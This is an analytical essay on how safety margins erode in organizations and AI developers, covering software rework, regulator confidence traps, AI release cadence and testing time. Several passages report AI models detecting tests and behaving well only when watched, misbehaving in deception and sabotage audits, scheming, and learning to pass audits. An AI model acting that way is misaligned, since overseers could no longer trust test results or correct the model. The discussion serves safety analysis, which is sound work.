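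Rework is the best documented of these mechanisms in software. Hazhir Rahmandad studied it at a large IT company, and Rahmandad, in *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, gives the equations:

features released = developers × productivity × (1 − error rate × share of errors found in testing).

Pressure raises both productivity and the error rate. Testers send faulty features back, and developers have to redo them. The next table applies Rahmandad's parameters to 100 developers, all working on new features. Testing finds 90% of errors, and a pressure of 1 means developers have exactly as much work as they can finish on schedule at their normal pace.

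| Pressure | Features written per month | Share with errors | Features released per month | Released features with a hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 40% | 6.4 | 6% |
| 1.15 | 11.4 | 44% | 6.8 | 7% |
| 1.40 | 12.7 | 62% | 5.7 | 14% |
| 2.00 | 13.3 | 80% | 3.7 | 29% |

At double the normal pressure, developers write a third more features but release 42% fewer. Releases therefore rise and then fall as pressure increases, like the curve from psychology, even though the developers never slow down. With these parameters, output also cannot fall below about 3.7 features a month, so rework alone could not tip a team that had to deliver only three.

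In Rahmandad's simulation, a team that normally receives six feature requests a month recovered from four months at ten a month, but not from four months at 13. After the larger surge, it stayed in what Rahmandad calls "firefighting", with a growing queue of features and lower output than before.

### Capability erosion in two software teams

This simple version absurdly implies that a company could avoid collapse by testing less, because errors that nobody finds need no rework. Rahmandad therefore expanded the model to include products that customers already use. Customers report the hidden errors months later, and developers have to leave their current work to fix them.

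That delay creates what *Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) calls the adaptation trap. Managers look for the best workload by raising it a little and watching what happens. This is sensible, but they see the extra output before they see the repairs, so they settle on a workload that the organization cannot sustain. Unlike the capability trap, the adaptation trap doesn't require managers to cut maintenance or improvement, because they can overload a team just by learning from its results.

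Rahmandad's parameters show how large the mistake can be. If a new product has no customers yet, managers might raise pressure from 1 to 1.15, see output rise from 6.4 to 6.8 features a month, and promise customers 6.8. A release of 40 features now contains about three with hidden errors, and repairing them at every affected customer takes 30 of the 100 developers. The other 70 release 4.8 features a month. At normal pressure, repairs would have taken 25 developers, and the other 75 would also have released 4.8. The extra pressure no longer raises output, but managers have still promised 6.8, so unfinished features pile up at two a month and push the team past the peak of its curve.

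Old errors can also cause new ones, because developers build each release on the code of the last. Rahmandad expects this loop to start late and to be the hardest to reverse. The trap is deeper when managers raise the workload quickly and when repairs take longer to arrive. Longer release cycles lengthen that delay, so frequent releases have at least the advantage of exposing an unsustainable workload sooner.

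The two teams in the study worked for the same company and shared some of its sites. "Alpha" had about 150 people and had once led its market. By the time of the study, its releases were late and full of faults, and repairs for individual customers took 30–50% of its developers' time. One supposedly minor release included more than 1,000 bug fixes. "Beta", with just over 80 people, delivered good software on time and spent less than 10% of its developers' time on such repairs. Rahmandad drew on company records and 70 interviews, followed by 20 more. In the interviews, Alpha's developers said they had little time for code reviews or detailed planning.

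This evidence covers a longer period than the stress experiments and comes from work that resembles AI model development. But it covers only two teams, chosen because their results differed. Alpha had also been through several acquisitions and mergers, which could have damaged its code and routines without any adaptation trap. Rahmandad built the model from the interviews but did not compare its output with either team's monthly records, so nobody has shown that Alpha passed a tipping point rather than declining steadily.

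AI coding tools change several of these quantities at once. They can raise the rate at which a team resolves findings, and a stress curve would not apply to them, but their output could still need rework. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) cites a GitClear analysis of millions of lines of code written from 2020 to 2024. Duplicated blocks of code increased eightfold over those years, and code churn, a measure of how much code developers soon rewrite, doubled. The analysis ends before the current coding models appeared and does not isolate the effect of AI from other changes in the same period. If newer models make fewer errors, the peak of the curve moves towards higher workloads, but the team may end up as close to its tipping point as before if developers respond by releasing more.

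## The confidence trap between operators and regulators

To counter eroding goals, Marais and Leveson proposed a standard that someone outside the organization sets and enforces. But an outside regulator can become lax too. Regulators depend on the companies they oversee for information and technical knowledge, and a company with few failures seems to need less watching. Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, built a system dynamics model of how this can end in disaster. In what they call the confidence trap, a regulator and an operator (a company that runs a hazardous technology, such as an airline) both take the absence of accidents as evidence of safety. The regulator cooperates more and checks less, and neither side sees evidence to the contrary until the disaster happens.

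In most of the earlier models, a decline in safety leads to further decline through a reinforcing loop. All five loops in this model are balancing loops, which ought to keep the system stable. The equations and parameters are in a supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*.

### Five balancing loops

The learning loop works as it should. A new type of aircraft or chemical plant has problems at first. Engineers study each failure and improve the safety guidelines, so failures become rarer and engineers have less to learn from. With the model's parameters, common failures fall from 3.3 a year at the start to 1.1 a year after three years.

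This success weakens protection through the cooperation loop. As common failures become rarer, the regulator perceives less risk, trusts the operator's competence more and agrees to relax protective measures, for example by letting it postpone maintenance or work to wider tolerances. Such measures make up the protective capacity, the buffer that keeps a dangerous event from turning into a disaster. Two equations link it to trust:

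cooperation = (trust / reference trust) × normal cooperation

desired protective capacity = 1 − cooperation.

Suppose trust is at its reference value of 0.8. If normal cooperation, the level an industry regards as usual, is 0.5, then cooperation and desired capacity are both 0.5. If normal cooperation is 0.3, desired capacity is 0.7. Actual capacity moves toward desired capacity with a delay of 24 months. Starting from 0.8, it would fall in the first month by (0.8 − 0.5) / 24 = 0.0125 in the first case and by (0.8 − 0.7) / 24 ≈ 0.0042 in the second.

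In the drift loop, the operator's managers pursue productivity at the expense of safety, until a disaster or a public warning makes the industry re-examine its practices:

monthly loss of operator safety = productivity shortfall × operator safety / 12.

Only common failures reduce productivity in the model, so drift is fastest when failures are frequent. The drift slows from 2.3% of operator safety a month at the start to 0.8% after three years. This pattern fits a company cutting corners to make up for lost time better than one that relaxes because all is going well. Complacency enters the model mainly through the regulator and the industry's standards.

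Those standards become outdated as technology and its uses change, losing 1/120 of their value each month. Failures prompt revisions, so when failures are rare, revisions are slow:

delay in updating standards = 12 / common failures per month.

The delay grows from about 44 months (12 / 0.27) at the start to about 11 years (12 / 0.091) three years later. Bhardwaj and Akkermans call this the freezing of standards, and only a disaster or a public warning unfreezes them.

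The last loop is whistleblowing. Some employees know that safety is slipping but look the other way until the gap between ideal and actual safety becomes too large:

safety gap = 1 − operator safety × safety of industry standards.

Both start at 0.7, so the gap starts at 0.51. Once the gap exceeds 0.72, a whistleblower goes public, which raises perceived risk and starts a review of the industry's practices.

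### Corrections that come too late

The likelihood of a disaster follows the safety gap with a delay of 24 months. Nothing happens while protective capacity is higher than this likelihood. When the likelihood exceeds capacity, a disaster occurs, and its size is proportional to the difference. The base run covers ten years, and the equations give roughly these values for the first four:

| Month | Common failures per year | Trust | Protective capacity | Likelihood of a disaster |
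|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 36 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

A manager who tracked only failures would see four years of improvement. A whistleblower goes public near month 52, and the disaster happens near month 63.

Perceived risk lags the failure rate by 24 months, trust lags perceived risk by 12, and protective capacity lags trust by another 24, for an average total lag of five years. In the fifth year, the regulator is therefore still reducing protection because of what engineers learned in the first. The same delays slow the correction. A public outcry raises perceived risk within about three months, but trust and capacity still take 12 and 24 months to respond, and the disaster comes 11 months after the warning.

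The loops restore balance only after a disaster. Perceived risk then jumps, the industry tightens its standards and operator safety improves sharply. The drive for reform peaks and then dies out over about 30 months, and safety begins to erode again.

Delays are only part of the explanation, because the cooperation loop responds to common failures, which are weak evidence about rare disasters. If operator safety and industry standards both stayed at 0.7, the likelihood of a disaster would still rise towards 0.51 while protective capacity fell towards 0.41, and the disaster would come after about eight years. If the regulator reacted faster to the falling failure rate, the disaster would come sooner.

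### Which changes prevent the disaster

Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each parameter by 10%, one at a time. At most 12 made a significant difference, and a disaster still occurred in all 24 runs that changed one of them. They then tried larger changes.

| Change | Result within ten years |
|---|---|
| Reference trust from 0.8 to 1.0 | Disaster comes much later and is less severe |
| Normal cooperation from 0.5 to 0.4 | Disaster |
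| Normal cooperation to 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 | No disaster |
| Whistleblowing threshold from 0.72 to 0.56 | No disaster, but six public warnings |
| Initial safety from 0.7 to 1.0 | Slower drift, without fundamental change |
| Trust responds 50% more strongly to perceived risk | Disaster comes later but is larger |
| Guidelines improve industry standards 1.5 or 1.75 times as much | Disaster |
| Guidelines improve industry standards twice as much | No disaster |
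| Normal cooperation 0.2, threshold 0.65 and guidelines 1.5 times as effective | No disaster, and one burst of warnings near the end |

Raising reference trust to 1.0 has the same effect as lowering normal cooperation to 0.4, because only the ratio of normal cooperation to reference trust matters. Bhardwaj and Akkermans reject the first remedy as unrealistic because it would mean that operators are normally trusted completely.

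"No disaster" also means only that none happened within 120 months. In the run with guidelines twice as effective, protective capacity ends at 0.45 and the likelihood of a disaster at 0.43. Capacity is still shrinking at that point, so a longer run might have ended in disaster.

The six warnings have a similar weakness. They keep operator safety from falling too far, but trust stays fairly high and protective capacity keeps sliding. The model also makes whistleblowing easier than it is. The whistleblower speaks up automatically when the gap reaches the threshold and is never wrong, and the industry takes the sixth warning as seriously as the first. *The anatomy of man-made disasters* (2023), an earlier conference abstract on the model, recommends rewarding and protecting whistleblowers while also protecting companies from false claims. The simulation includes no false claims, so it can't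 show how to balance these protections, which limits what we can learn from it about resignations and public warnings at AI companies.

### How much cooperation is too much

Bhardwaj and Akkermans recommend keeping cooperation within a "Goldilocks range", but their equations don't contain one. In the equations, cooperation only reduces protective capacity, so the best amount is always zero.

In practice, a regulator on good terms with companies learns things that a hostile one does not, as when immunity led pilots to report more near-collisions. A model with a Goldilocks range would have to include this benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator who doesn't cooperate at all knows about 40% of the hazards, that every 0.1 of cooperation reveals another 10%, and that protection works only against known hazards. Then:

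effective protection = (1 − cooperation) × (0.4 + cooperation).

The value is 0.40 without cooperation, peaks at 0.49 when cooperation is 0.3, and falls back to 0.40 when cooperation is 0.6. The best level of cooperation depends entirely on how much a regulator learns by cooperating. Until someone measures that, the simulation supports the claim that too much cooperation is dangerous, but not any particular limit.

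### Excess cooperation and regulatory capture

The usual explanation for a lax regulator is regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more narrowly. They say it occurs only when regulation is consistently turned from the public interest to the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*

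Excess cooperation requires no such intent. Both sides may want safety, but they have limited time and knowledge, and they misread a good safety record. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss conclude that capture is often misdiagnosed, which leaves room for this explanation. They also reject the older view that capture is all or nothing.

A regulator in the confidence trap should relax after a run of good years and become stricter when common failures increase. A captured regulator would instead stay lenient even as failures increased, and would relax when companies lobbied it or hired its officials. The simulation can't show whether confidence or capture is the cause, because either could make normal cooperation high.

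Bhardwaj and his colleagues apply the idea to Boeing, which shows signs of both the confidence trap and regulatory capture. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Boeing Fix Itself?*, Boeing's comparatively good record before the 737 MAX crashes led the FAA to let the company certify much of its own work. The agency also approved the removal of thousands of quality inspections per aircraft. That fits the confidence trap. But investigators found that Boeing managers had coerced employees who were acting on the FAA's behalf, which looks more like capture because it was intentional. The article's proposal to pause the movement of staff between Boeing and the FAA would also make sense as a remedy for capture.

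If a regulator is honestly mistaken, whistleblowers and red teams (people who deliberately look for weaknesses) can supply the information it lacks, but a captured regulator may already have that information and ignore it. *Law Proofing the Future* considers AI regulation especially prone to capture because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated. At least the first two conditions would also favour excess cooperation, since even an honest regulator would have to rely on developers to explain their models.

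### Numbers without units

Trust, cooperation, capacity and likelihood all run from 0 to 1, but nobody has measured any of them on that scale. When likelihood is 0.65 in this model, a disaster is certain if protective capacity is 0.64 and does not happen if it is 0.66, so the likelihood is not a 65% chance. A regulator can't tell whether its normal cooperation is 0.3 or 0.5, although that difference decides the outcome. To use the result, researchers would have to connect the scale to something they can count, such as inspections per flight hour or the share of approvals that a company grants itself.

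Bhardwaj and Akkermans also chose the values so that the base run would resemble the history of Alaska Airlines flight 261, and they picked some, including the whistleblowing threshold, specifically for this purpose. They openly call the run "history-friendly". It therefore isn't independent evidence for the theory. The model has 43 parameters, according to its documentation. With that many, other sets of loops could probably reproduce one accident just as well. The match is also loose, since Alaska's greasing intervals grew for more than a decade and the simulated disaster takes about five years.

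The 10% tests show that the disaster doesn't depend on fine-tuning a single number, but they don't remove this problem, because they all start from values that produce a disaster. The same equations can also produce a decade without one, as the runs with low cooperation show.

Some of the model's links could be tested without waiting for a disaster. If standards freeze as the model predicts, an industry's records should show fewer revisions as common failures become rarer, even while its technology keeps changing. If cooperation depends on trust, regulators should delegate more work to companies after quiet years than after troubled ones. A steady pace of revisions would count against the theory, as would delegation that followed budget cuts rather than the safety record.

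Such tests should include industries that have avoided disaster. The article draws on accounts of disasters, which raises the same selection problem as the Challenger case. It does cite a 2022 Guardian report on one near-disaster, a second US nuclear accident that whistleblowers averted. According to the model documentation, insiders or outside agencies gave advance warning of many major disasters, perhaps most. Those warnings failed to prevent the disasters, so they can't show how often warnings succeed.

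### Firms that are too big to fail

Bhardwaj and his colleagues later extended the theory to companies that a government can't allow to collapse. Their working paper *Icarus*, summarized in INSEAD Knowledge's *Can We Stop Giants From Failing Us?*, adds moral hazard to the confidence trap. Executives benefit when risks succeed, while others bear much of the loss when they fail. In the simulation, the combination makes disasters larger and more frequent. The summary also mentions earlier studies in which being too big to fail was not automatically harmful.

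Boeing, again the main example, is one of only two major makers of commercial aircraft and an important defence supplier. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with $62 million. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Downfall*, argues that Muilenburg's successor kept taking risks and that the FAA's later cap on production was only a token penalty.

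Boeing still wasn't protected from every loss. The 737 MAX was grounded worldwide, and the company later faced felony charges. Airbus, the other major manufacturer, must be almost as hard to replace, so size alone doesn't explain Boeing's record. A reader of *Can Boeing Fix Itself?* observed that parts from a supplier the two companies share seemed to cause trouble only at Boeing. The authors replied that they didn't know why, but suggested differences in certification and Boeing's push to raise production as possible causes.

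Two proposed remedies both reduce disasters in the simulation. One is the clawback, a contract term that makes executives repay part of their earnings after a serious failure. It works against moral hazard but does little about misplaced confidence. An executive who would have to repay $10 million, and who believes that the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, expects to lose only $1,000 a year. If the real risk is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, but the executive doesn't know that. Executives may also have left before the disaster, so a clawback would have to cover former staff.

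The other remedy is an independent specialist auditor, whom the regulator appoints and the company pays. This addresses the lack of information, provided that the auditor examines the operation itself and doesn't rely on its clean record. Hiring an auditor also outsources expertise, which the FAA was criticized for in INSEAD Knowledge, but the FAA delegated checks to Boeing's own employees, while here the company has no say in who checks it. Bhardwaj considers rebuilding expertise inside the regulator as an alternative, but doubts that regulators have the resources.

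AI companies may be acquiring the same protection. Bhardwaj (2025), in *If the AI bubble does burst, taxpayers could end up with the bill*, argues that as hospitals, schools and courts come to depend on AI, governments may have to rescue its suppliers as they rescued banks in 2008. That argument is about insolvency rather than safety. A government can keep a company in business and still ban an unsafe product, as the grounding of the 737 MAX showed. The safety margin would shrink if regulators hesitated to restrict a dangerous model because too many public services already used it.

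## How release cadence could change the safety margin

None of the simulations so far represents an AI developer, but critics of rapid AI releases reason in much the same way. A company that releases models more often has less time to test each one, and shorter testing misses more problems. The company then learns about one model's faults only after releasing several others, which may share them. The safety margin therefore shrinks, even though each release looks much like the one before. This argument is plausible, but every step depends on how developers work.

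### Release intervals

The pace depends on which releases one counts. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship models from seven companies. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If all seven companies release equally often, an 8-day gap means each releases a flagship model every 56 days.

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index. The table uses Epoch's dates and scores up to mid-August 2026. It leaves out minor updates, which make companies harder to compare, by counting only models that beat their developer's previous best by at least one point. Each gap between these models is counted in the year it ended.

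| Average gap between major releases | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 161 days | 117 days | 144 days |
| 2025 | 120 days | 80 days | 86 days |
| January to mid-August 2026 | 44 days | 66 days | 134 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic sped up their releases, while Google slowed down in 2026. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, which counts each company's major models, also finds more frequent releases at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google, Meta or DeepSeek.

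OpenAI's releases have since slowed. Its next clear advance after GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was GPT-6 Astra, which came 133 days later and went to businesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, another 75 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November, about two and a half months apart on average, according to the announcements listed in its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

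### Time for testing

Reported testing times have fallen further than release intervals. GPT-4 went through six months of testing before its release in 2023, while testers had days for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the new schedule "reckless". In July 2026, some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had days to study a model, when they used to have weeks. These are testers' accounts rather than company records, and they may not all refer to the same kinds of test.

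Frequent releases don't have to mean short testing, though, because a company can test several models at once:

models in testing = releases per month × months of testing per model.

A company that releases a model every two months and tests each for six months has three models in testing at any time. It can also start testing before training ends, as Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI plans to do. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's head, argues that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, so testing just before release comes too late. But when testing starts early, the final model may differ from the version testers saw. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble* reports that critics already complain of this at OpenAI.

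A fixed waiting period would also protect testing time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with the last approved model. They consider that delay too short to give society much extra time, but the wait could give testers two months with each model while slowing development only modestly.

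Testing several models at once takes more people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in total, on Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. A developer releasing a new model every two months would need two full-time reviewers to give each model a check of this size, which it could easily afford. Working full time, the six reviewers could have finished in about three weeks, but not in a few days.

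Access to the model is harder to get than staff. Outside testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage limits, according to Axios. Companies also grant this access voluntarily. The first step of the argument therefore describes what some companies do, not an unavoidable result of rapid release.

### What a short test misses

Some dangers take a long time to find. The Digital Speaker mentions threats from GPT-4 that were discovered only after two months. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a certain flaw and have the same chance of finding it each day. A one-week test would miss it 89% of the time, and a six-month test only 5% of the time. annawang (2026) adds in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, such as those involving memory, long tasks or swarms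 of agents. Models may therefore need longer testing while testers get less time to do it.

More testing time doesn't solve every problem. According to Axios, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass six months of testing as easily as a week. Money can also limit testing. One testing company was asked for a harder cybersecurity test, which would require unpublished software flaws that can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

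A short test is also less of a concern when the developer has already assessed a similar or stronger model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to judge whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

### Lessons that arrive late

While a company works out what went wrong with one model, it keeps releasing others. If correction takes 12 months and the company releases a model every two months, six more models come out in the meantime. Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of Opus 5 relied partly on its earlier assessment of Fable 5. In August, after both models were public, the company raised its risk estimate for unintended behaviour from very low to low.

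Many corrections are faster than that. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model o4-mini after less than a week because monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. In January 2026 it made a less conspicuous mistake, accidentally lowering a setting for how long GPT-5.2 reasons before it answers, and took 25 days to restore the setting.

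A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it from everyone at once. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release because of a US export-control order, and began restoring it on 1 July. Discovering a problem and then finding its cause is therefore likely to be the slow part of a correction.

### A toy model of cadence

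A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let M be the safety margin and M0 its original size. Each release removes a fraction d of the current margin, and the company makes n releases a month. Corrections work to restore the original margin with a delay of t months:

monthly change in M = (M0 − M) / t − d × n × M.

The margin settles where corrections balance losses:

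M = M0 / (1 + d × n × t).

| Case | n | d | t | Margin settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release every two months | 0.5 | 5% | 12 months | 77% |
| Two releases a month | 2 | 5% | 12 months | 45% |
| Two a month, each a quarter as harmful | 2 | 1.25% | 12 months | 77% |
| Two a month, correction four times as fast | 2 | 5% | 3 months | 77% |
| Two a month, correction in one month | 2 | 5% | 1 month | 91% |
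| Two a month, correction four times as slow | 2 | 5% | 48 months | 17% |

Only the product of the three numbers matters. If a company releases four times as often and each release removes a quarter as much margin, cadence makes no difference. If each release removes as much as before but rapid release makes correction more than four times as fast, it helps. The last row shows what could happen if the same few people had to handle the lessons from four times as many releases, and each lesson took four times as long. This is a mild version of the overload that Rudolph and Repenning described, without a tipping point.

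If a company switched from the first row to the second, its margin would fall gradually, from 77% to about 64% after three months and 49% after a year.

### Whether smaller releases do less harm

If the harm from a release is proportional to the gain in capability, Epoch's scores suggest that the recent acceleration in releases has made little difference. Between September 2024 and August 2025, new models raised the record on the index five times, on average every 66 days and by 2.7 points. Over the next ten months they raised it seven times, on average every 44 days and by 1.8 points. The intervals and the gains both shrank by a third, so the record rose at about the same rate in both periods.

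The frontier has advanced faster since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It has gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. If harm rises with capability, this faster progress matters more than the number of releases, and a company could not protect its safety margin by saving the same progress for one large release a year.

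Harm may not grow in proportion to capability. A small gain can take a model past a dangerous threshold, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one respect. Haiku 5.5 was well below Anthropic's best models overall, but it predicted some properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic's tests caught this, but a company that relied only on the overall ranking would have missed it. Every release also risks ordinary mistakes, such as OpenAI's wrong setting, which have little to do with how much the model has improved.

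Small steps are easier to check because testers can look for differences from the model before. But a company that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a long series of small increases in risk, as in the earlier example of damage to the shuttle's seals.

### What rapid software release shows

Software companies have more experience with frequent releases. In 2011 Mozilla switched to releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch. With the six-week schedule, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after a release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after users started it.

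*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) found that Firefox's testers ran the whole set of tests before the switch to rapid releases, but afterward concentrated on the features with the highest risk. Mozilla also had to hire more contractors to keep up with testing, which is partly why quality did not suffer. This evidence supports both sides, since correction became faster but testing became narrower.

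Surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, have generally found that teams that release often also have fewer failed changes and recover faster, so speed and stability don't always conflict. This doesn't prove that releasing more often would make a team more stable, because well-run teams may be good at both.

These results apply best to faults that users notice. A crash produces a report within seconds, while a dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone misuses it, however many people use the model. Repairs also differ, because a programmer can often fix a browser by changing a few lines, while an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, then check that the change has not caused a new problem. Rapid release probably shortens t for common, visible faults, but there is much less reason to expect this for rare ones, which matter most for the risk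 of disaster.

### Harm that no update can undo

Even a fast correction can come too late. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review* uses both cases to show that a single approved change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. In the toy model, a correction time of 45 minutes would leave the margin almost intact, so a healthy average margin does not rule out a disastrous release.

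A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have copied them. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* lists 223 releases from ten large developers, and at least 61 of those releases have downloadable weights.

Open models also limit the benefit of withdrawing a hosted model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached a level on Epoch's index that closed models had first passed in November 2025. If a dangerous ability reaches open models after the same lag, withdrawing the first hosted model that has it delays public access by only about seven months.

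Suppose a tenth of the harm from each release is permanent. With d at 5%, each release then lowers M0 itself by 0.5%. After five years, M0 would be 14% lower with one release every two months and 45% lower with two a month. Faster correction would not restore any of this loss. Smaller releases would help only if they also did less permanent harm.

### Competition between developers

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company that delays a release by three months today may therefore lose its lead, which gives companies a reason not to slow down alone.

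*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition has also pushed companies to build better tools for making models behave as intended. One example is Petri, an AI auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other misconduct in another model. A separate model then scores the results. In 2025, these scores improved at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI even as their models became more capable. In the toy model, this would mean d was falling while n rose.

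The evidence that competition caused the improvement is weak. Rinehart excludes Elon Musk's xAI from the improvement, although it competed in the same market. Not every release improves on the last. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5, though less than Mythos 5. Companies that use an audit score as a training target may also end up with models that are good at passing the audit. Rinehart accepts that the trend is not guaranteed to continue with much more capable models.

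Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use as assistants. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this as one of the main arguments for racing, but they reject racing because it sacrifices caution for competitive advantage. If the argument is right, slower development would also delay corrections. But the argument supports building powerful models more than releasing them often, since a company can give researchers access to a model before releasing it.

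In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when that risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

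Their equations show how much risk companies might tolerate. Suppose that two companies' profits grow by 20% a year if both race. Suppose also that safety research advances at half their top speed, so profits grow by 10% a year if both keep pace with it. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever the companies are ahead of safety research, pacing is more profitable for both only when that risk is more than about 10%. The companies in this calculation ignore everyone else's losses, so they would accept far more danger than the public should.

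Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide their progress until they release a model, because one company can build a large lead before a rival responds. Earlier public release could therefore make the race less intense. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This would give outsiders a better view of progress, but it would also give companies a new reason to release a model before testers had finished with it.

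### AI-assisted review

AI systems can do part of the testing. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had outperformed human participants in 23 of 24 safety tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. The system found weaknesses in safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. A few days may be enough for tests like these. If testers in the earlier example worked ten times as fast, a one-week test would miss the flaw 31% of the time instead of 89%.

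AI also speeds up development. OpenAI's AI agents now produce more than three days of research output for every human day, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). If releases became three times as frequent and correction three times as fast, the margin in the toy model would stay the same. AI would improve safety only if it sped up correction more than releases.

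DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in software delivery stability. It suggested that AI makes it easy to write more code at once, and that larger changes are more likely to fail. The coding tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but larger changes still take longer to understand.

Automated reviews can also share a blind spot. In one of Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5.5, for example, another Claude model graded the answers. If both models miss the same kind of problem, repeating the test will not reveal it.

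Staff may also come to understand their own models less well. *Lessons from External Review* warns that over-reliance on AI could cause organizational drift and create weaknesses that a later model could exploit. Two of the review's members used a formal method to weigh DeepMind's evidence. They did not find the results directly useful, but they valued having to examine the evidence from different angles. If an AI system had done the work for them, they would have received the results without examining the evidence this way.

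In the toy model, AI-assisted review would then shorten t for familiar problems but might lengthen it for new ones, because staff would have less practice at working them out. Managers would mostly see the familiar problems, so they could easily conclude that the change had no drawbacks. A company could preserve some of its staff's skill by having people repeat a random sample of the reviews without seeing the AI system's results. Comparing the two sets of results would also show how often the people and the AI system each miss something.

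## Are AI developers drifting or learning?

The toy model shows how rapid releases could shrink the safety margin, but not whether AI developers have let their standards slip. Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for such a slip are in place. They identify four mechanisms that preceded the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and find all four at today's leading AI companies.

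Competition between a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to wait. A company develops false assurance when it treats passed tests and uneventful releases as evidence that its next, more capable model will be safe too. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information, which creates what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Outside oversight is weak because the companies write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. The expertise needed to check frontier models also accumulates mostly inside the companies that build them.

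Barkett and colleagues concede that revised policies and departing safety researchers do not prove normalization of deviance, because one would expect the same from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI companies employ substantial safety teams and discuss the dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

### A test and its weak point

Barkett and colleagues propose to distinguish drift from learning by studying how companies revise their safety frameworks. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and make its thresholds more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive, and the clauses that let it adjust to competitors should become more entrenched. They leave the test to future work.

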